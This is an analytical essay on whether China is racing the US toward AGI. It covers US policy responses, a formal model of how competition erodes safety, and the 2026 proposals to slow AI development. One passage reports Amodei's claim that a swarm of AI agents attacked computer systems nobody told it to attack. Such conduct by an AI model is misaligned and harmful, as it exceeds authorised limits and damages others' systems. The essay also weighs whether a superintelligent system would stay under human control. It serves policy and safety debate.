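A small gap between Chinese and American models does not show that the Chinese state is racing, because following is much easier than leading. A follower already knows that a method works and can often read how it works. Companies have stayed close to the leaders without any national program. By Raschka's figures, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the best closed models when it came out in 2024, and nobody concluded that America had a crash program. A fast follower would also produce the pattern we see, with new Chinese models arriving a few months after each American advance. A large gap would not have ruled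 out a race either, since a country can race and lose.

The gap does matter for Kuiken's precautionary argument. If Beijing decided now to race to build AGI, Chinese companies would start only a few months behind, and Americans would have less time to notice and respond than they would have had in 2024.

### What the state is doing

The success of R1 gave the Chinese government an obvious opportunity to start a national program. Within weeks, Liang had met Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping, which ChinaTalk's believer took as serious recognition from the state. The sceptic pointed out that the best seats at Xi's meeting went to hardware companies such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD. Liang's talk with Li was supposedly about the government's annual work report, which repeated the previous year's "AI+" initiative and called for wider use of large models and for AI in phones and computers. At about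 the same time, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition".

In January 2025 the state-controlled Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support for AI over five years. Its chairman called large models "a strategic pillar for ensuring national security". Alibaba promised to invest more in cloud and AI hardware over three years than it had in the previous decade.

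| Investor | Amount | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of China | $140 billion over five years | $28 billion |
| Alibaba | $52.4 billion over three years | $17.5 billion |
| Stargate (planned) | not given | $100 billion |
| Amazon | 2024 spending | $77.8 billion |
| Microsoft | 2024 spending | $75.6 billion |
| Google | 2024 spending | $52.6 billion |

*Figures from ChinaTalk. Stargate is a data-centre venture led by OpenAI and SoftBank.*

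The comparison is rough, because Amazon's total includes warehouses and the Chinese figures are for promised spending. It also compares a Chinese state bank with American companies spending their own and their investors' money, so it shows who is spending more but not whether either government is directing a race. Where the money goes is better evidence. The Bank of China is offering loans, equity, bonds, insurance and leasing, and it covers robotics, drones, new materials and biomanufacturing as well as chips and models. Its chairman named computing centres as a priority, but a government racing to build AGI would hardly spread its money so widely or rely on cautious state bankers to invest it.

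The two debaters also disagreed about why no one in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips, as American companies were. The believer blamed American export controls. The sceptic said that China had added an estimated million or more AI chips in 2024, enough in number for several such clusters, but had scattered them among small data centres that were often half idle. Both explanations are probably partly right, since many of those chips were weaker than the ones American companies were buying. But a crash program could have pooled the chips China had, and by April 2025 nobody had done so.

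China still had far less computing power than the United States in late 2026. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Those shares count chips by location, so China's share excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions in July 2026, three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. This suggests, though only weakly because serving customers differs from training models, that the government was not giving one of China's best laboratories all the chips it could use.

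Moonshot also planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within days, and Chinese officials encourage this kind of openness. American companies can download the models too, so the policy makes more sense for a country that is behind and wants its technology widely used than for one that hopes to reach AGI first and keep the advantage.

### The five-year plan

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, the government's most important planning document, covers 2026 to 2030. It includes an instruction to "explore pathways toward" the development of AGI, which Qian quotes in ChinaTalk. The legislature passed the plan on March 12, 2026, and the government published it the next day. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

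The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, so whether official statements mention AGI depends on the translation. The Politburo, the party's top leadership body, used the term in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. A later article in People's Daily, the party's newspaper, explained that it meant systems that can do many tasks, rather than specialised ones. The industry ministry then invited projects under the same heading, with data centres of just 1,024 chips, and listed them alongside the metaverse.

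The writer Johanna Costigan still reads the term as "general-purpose" in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert views on the plan. Qian thinks that reading no longer works, because the plan's next sentence deals separately with general-purpose large models. The state news agency Xinhua supports her view in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), which translates the phrase as "artificial general intelligence". Qian is probably right, since the planners evidently had in mind something beyond the models they already had.

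But the five-year plan gives AGI only half a sentence, and the verb is "explore". In Euclera's English translation, AGI comes at the end of a list of technologies to encourage, after AI agents, robots and swarms, with no budget, deadline or lead laboratory. Costigan observes that the government's work report for 2026, which is a one-year plan, doesn't mention AGI. The five-year plan then has a long chapter on AI+, which covers crop breeding, power grids, AI tutors, care for the elderly, smartphones and disaster relief, and aims for advantages in "AI industrial applications".

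Even half a sentence about AGI in a five-year plan may matter in China. A commenter on the LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* argued that these plans usually affect how the party judges provincial leaders for promotion, so the phrase would commit state resources in a way that earlier documents had not. Local officials may well respond by building AGI parks and institutes. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong had already announced AGI initiatives, mostly aimed at health care, city management and other ordinary uses. This would produce many small projects rather than a single large one like the Manhattan Project.

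Other parts of the plan better support the view that China is racing to build AGI. Martin Chorzempa, an economist writing in DigiChina, counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan, and noted military language about winning "the strategic initiative" in fierce international competition. The government also promised "extraordinary measures" to support AI and other advanced technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The planners asked for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which ChinaTalk's sceptic had found missing a year earlier.

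China is certainly competing with the United States for leadership in AI. But Chorzempa points out that the American AI Action Plan has similar language, including a call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Both governments use such language too often for it to prove that either has a crash program. The clusters are a more serious sign, but they are only at the stage of a feasibility study, which a government orders before it has decided whether to go ahead. The rest of the computing policy aims to reduce waste. In the same forum, Kendra Schaefer, a partner at Trivium China, says the planners want to stop local officials from building unneeded data centres and to send work to idle ones.

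ChinaTalk's editors judged in 2025 that the sceptic had won the debate, and the plan does not change that conclusion. Qian describes Beijing in 2026 as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that it is coming soon and will change everything. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly describes Chinese developers as racing "along other axes of progress" because of limits on the industry and the government's priorities.

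Some critics on LessWrong thought AI safety writers had badly misjudged China by expecting the Communist Party to fear AI, perhaps enough to support a pause, and by not changing their minds when events went the other way. This is a fair criticism of anyone who took Chinese regulation as a promise of restraint, and Lovely leaned toward that reading when he cited the party's safety document of July 2024. It also counts against Gwern's view that China wasn't putting money into AI. But a government can be unafraid of AI, and eager to have more of it, without having a program to build AGI first.

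The claim that the Chinese state is running such a program remains unsupported two years after Helberg made it. Public evidence now counts against it, because money, chips and official instructions are spread across the economy. A secret program could still exist, but it would have to draw on China's small share of global computing power, which is already too little for Chinese companies. Opinion in Beijing could also change. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who sees AGI as machines that can perceive and act in the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo at a session chaired by Xi, and Qian thinks scientists like him are gradually gaining influence. If they persuade the leadership, the first sign will probably be the government moving from studying very large computing clusters to building them for particular laboratories.

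## Whether talk of a race creates one, and what winning would bring

In his title, Lovely accused the hawks of manufacturing an arms race, but he wrote little about how they would do it. In Obsolete, he called fear of a mysterious enemy "the ultimate justification to cut any corner and race ahead without a real plan" and warned against inciting a second Cold War.

The argument has four steps. Hawks say China is racing to build AGI. The United States responds with a large program of its own. Chinese leaders see this and start one too, which makes the original claim true. Both countries then cut safety work to save time, because each fears the other will finish first.

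Any of these steps might not happen. Washington could ignore the hawks, or Beijing could choose not to respond. The two countries could also race without becoming careless if safety work took little time.

### Why racing could make AI less safe

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how competition leads developers to neglect safety. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down, and going from complete safety to none helps a team as much as one more unit of capability.

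The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the second team could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.5. Winning would be worth about 0.5 to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so it would take the risk. The leader can prevent this by cutting its own safety to 0.6. The second team would then have to go below 0.3 to win, which is worth no more to it than staying behind, so the leader wins with a 40 percent chance of disaster.

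The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity in the example rises from 0.5 to 1, safety falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent, though the technology hasn't changed. Raising enmity is the most direct way race talk could do harm, since hawks on each side tell their own country that the other's victory would be a catastrophe.

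False alarms could also do harm. Armstrong and his colleagues did not model mistaken beliefs, but their formula suggests that, with enmity at 1, a leader that was 0.8 ahead but believed it was only 0.2 ahead would cut its safety level from 0.8 to 0.2.

Accurate information does not necessarily help, however. For two teams with enmity at 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 50 percent if neither team knows its own capability or the other's, and 67 percent if both teams know both. Lovely wanted better evidence about China before America decided to race. In this model, such evidence makes a race safer only if it shows that the rival is far behind.

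The numbers are illustrations, not forecasts, and they depend on strong assumptions. The model assumes that the first AI settles everything, that every precaution slows development, and that the teams are already racing. Because of that last assumption, it can't show that talk would start a race. A commenter on LessWrong's page *AI arms race* objected that developers may need some safety just to make their systems work. That is plausible for ordinary reliability, because customers won't pay for an AI agent that ignores instructions, but less so for rare or hidden failures, which customers may not notice until it is too late.

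### What America would do after winning

In a comment on the essay, Gwern challenges the hawks by assuming that the United States wins the race and asking what it would do with its lead. In this scenario, America's race provokes China into racing, but America still reaches AGI a year or two earlier. Other countries would then know that AGI was possible and could steal or imitate the first one.

If the United States built AGI first, it could hack Chinese AI programs on a huge scale, stopping short of nuclear war. It could ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. It could share its AGI with the Communist Party, or license it, to buy the party off. Or it could do nothing and have a year of economic growth above 10 percent before China's AGIs arrived.

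Gwern mostly expects readers to see the problems with these options themselves. The hacking campaign would be an attack on a nuclear power and would have to last as long as China kept trying. China could veto action by the UN Security Council, and bombing its mainland could start the war that everyone wants to avoid. Licensing AGI would give away the lead that the race was meant to secure, and doing nothing would let China catch up.

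Gwern also dismisses the idea of asking the AGIs for a plan, since this wouldn't help if Americans would refuse to carry out the only plans that would work. Gwern's example is the mathematician John von Neumann's proposal to bomb Moscow before the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons. In theory this could have preserved the American monopoly, but no president was going to do it. Gwern dismisses the idea too quickly, because a system much smarter than people might find an option that nobody has thought of. But a government that counts on this doesn't yet have a plan.

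Aschenbrenner has an answer to Gwern. He thinks that even a short lead in superintelligence would be militarily decisive, so the United States could dictate terms to China before it caught up. That would be coercion, which is close to the first option on Gwern's list, and China would expect it. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were nearing AGI might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort. A large American lead could look to them like "a closing window". Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to overwhelm every other source of national strength. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on an AI that can defeat a nuclear power and still obeys its makers, and racing makes that obedience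 harder to ensure.

Others reply that a lead would give the leader time to make AI safe. Armstrong and his colleagues' formula partly supports this, because a bigger lead allows more safety, but greater enmity reduces it. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.8. If a crash program lengthened the lead to 0.5 but doubled the enmity to 1, safety would fall to 0.5. Racing makes the leader safer only if its lead grows proportionally more than the enmity.

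The American lead may also be too short to use for safety work. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By 2026, the best public Chinese models were only months behind. Even if unreleased American models make the lead longer, the United States would probably lose most or all of it by spending a whole year on safety, unless China slowed down too.

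### What happened to the recommendation

Congress did not create the AGI program in 2025. In the defence policy act it passed that December, it told the Pentagon to form a committee on the future of AI, with AGI among its subjects, a much smaller step than paying companies to build AGI.

The White House took up the idea of a race but not the commission's goal. It began its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by stating that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. According to Transformer, the administration planned to remove regulatory barriers, speed up permits for AI infrastructure, discourage state AI laws and have the government, especially the Defense Department, buy more AI. Helberg, who has since become an under secretary of state, had suggested faster permits in 2024.

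But several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, defined winning as the world running on American technology instead of China's. The commission wanted the government to reach a particular capability first, while Sacks wanted American companies to win customers.

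Like the commission, Trump invoked the Manhattan Project when he created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, comparing the two efforts in urgency and ambition. But the mission's purpose differed from that of the commission's proposal. The order directed the Department of Energy to combine government supercomputers and scientific data to train AI models that would speed up scientific discovery, and it did not set AGI as a goal.

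Replacing AGI with market share as the goal made the race less alarming but harder to end. The administration wrote in the Action Plan that America had to win "just like we won the space race". An essay in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, objects that the space race had a clear end, with a flag on the Moon, while AI has none. The commission's definition of AGI was muddled, but it at least gave the government a point at which it could stop racing, which a goal of market share does not.

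### Who promoted the race framing

In 2017, years before the commission, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company could not compete without billions of dollars from the government, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". When Helberg made a similar claim to Reuters in 2024, there was still no public evidence for it.

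Other companies had their own reasons to talk about China. Scale AI, which prepares training data and sells to the military, won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The day after Trump's inauguration, its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, ran a full-page newspaper ad saying "America Must Win the AI War." A campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests for powerful models, would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments to the government on the Action Plan, and used it to support every request, including looser copyright rules for training data.

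Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described the result to Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." But companies that warn about China and win contracts may not have won them because of the warnings, and the warnings may be true even if the companies profit from them.

Not everyone who promoted the framing did so for money. Some officials who shaped the Biden administration's limits on chip exports came from research circles worried about catastrophic risks from AI. They believed that AGI might come soon and that the first country to have it could dominate the rest. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with such risks, funded some of the institutes behind this work and is also the main funder of Transformer. Lovely blames China hawks in his title, but some of the people most worried about AGI helped build the case for racing.

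The race framing supported opposite policies. Anthropic argued that America had to deny China advanced chips to stay ahead, while the chipmaker Nvidia argued that America would win by selling its technology to the world. Calling AI a race does not settle what officials should do, which helps to explain why so many lobbyists found the framing useful.

It could make safety rules easier to remove, though. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, the same day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks said R1 showed that Trump was right, because the order had hampered American companies without regard to whether China would restrict its own. R1 can hardly have caused a decision made on the day of its release, so China served as a justification for something Trump had already chosen to do.

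### Whether China answered American words

If American talk were driving Chinese policy, Chinese officials should be citing it when they argue for faster work or weaker safeguards. The nearest example in Transformer's account comes from Samm Sacks, who was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan appeared. At one meeting there, a Chinese participant said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were advocating safety guardrails. The remark supports Lovely's fear because it concerns American words rather than chips. But it is a single remark, reported second-hand, and it doesn't show that officials changed any policy.

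China's clearer reactions followed American actions. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* describes China's limits on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips, as retaliation for American limits on technology exports. More recently, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle*, China has been moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed. Its leaders are responding to what American models can do, because they fear that the United States could use them to attack Chinese networks.

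The timing of Chinese decisions is also weak evidence that American talk of a race caused them. The Bank of China announced its trillion yuan of AI support two months after the commission's recommendation, but that was also the month R1 came out. The five-year plan mentions AGI, but the Politburo had used the term in 2023, before the commission wrote about it. Chip controls, DeepSeek's success and American speeches all pushed China towards more investment and self-reliance, and the public record doesn't show how much each contributed.

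Lovely's prediction has not come true, since China has no visible crash program. But it has not had a fair test, because the United States never started the program that was supposed to provoke a Chinese one.

### The 2026 proposals to slow down

On July 28, 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. Choussat and Khoja (2026) report in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message.

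In his essay, published on September 12, Amodei wrote that AI was now speeding up its own development and that a swarm of AI agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had told it to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

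The race shaped Amodei's proposal. Bauschard writes that Amodei made it a condition that democracies slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also asked Washington to protect that lead by not selling China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment and by stopping China from using data centres abroad.

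Washington responded with hostility, usually citing China. Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He also called the push for an AI slowdown a conspiracy, Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China, though Amodei had not asked for one.

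China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". One expert it quoted, Ma Jihua, said of American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running" (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). State media have an interest in dismissing American proposals, but the objection to the chip restrictions is not just propaganda. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also denied China the computing power for advanced AI.

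Race framing thus damaged the proposal on both sides. Trump and Johnson used China as a reason not to slow down, and the provisions meant to reassure Americans about China gave Beijing a reason to reject the rest. There were other obstacles too. European governments said that halting AI was not an option, according to Hsiao, and companies in every country stand to lose money by slowing down. Some opponents also worried about enforcement. The National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank, argued that China takes the benefits of international agreements while avoiding their obligations, so AI rules would bind the United States more than China (NIPP 2026). Choussat and Khoja think that auditors with broad access to the main AI companies could catch cheating, though both governments would have to let foreigners see some of their most valuable secrets.

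The two governments kept talking despite their rivalry. They had already planned a dialogue on AI risks by July, when *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advised limiting it to technical matters and leaving out export controls. At a summit in Washington in late September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). They also scheduled what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

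Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, two years to the day after Lovely published his essay. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance, a minor outlet, reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that they had agreed on minimum guardrails, and that the United States had tightened its limits on AI chips just before the meeting. An incident channel can help prevent a crisis, but it doesn't require either side to slow down.

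Anthropic took the first step of Amodei's plan without waiting for its rivals or either government. In his September essay, he committed the company to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed principles for AI legislation and set out voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. Letting evaluators in barely reduces America's lead, so it is weak evidence that any company would accept a delay long enough for China to catch up.
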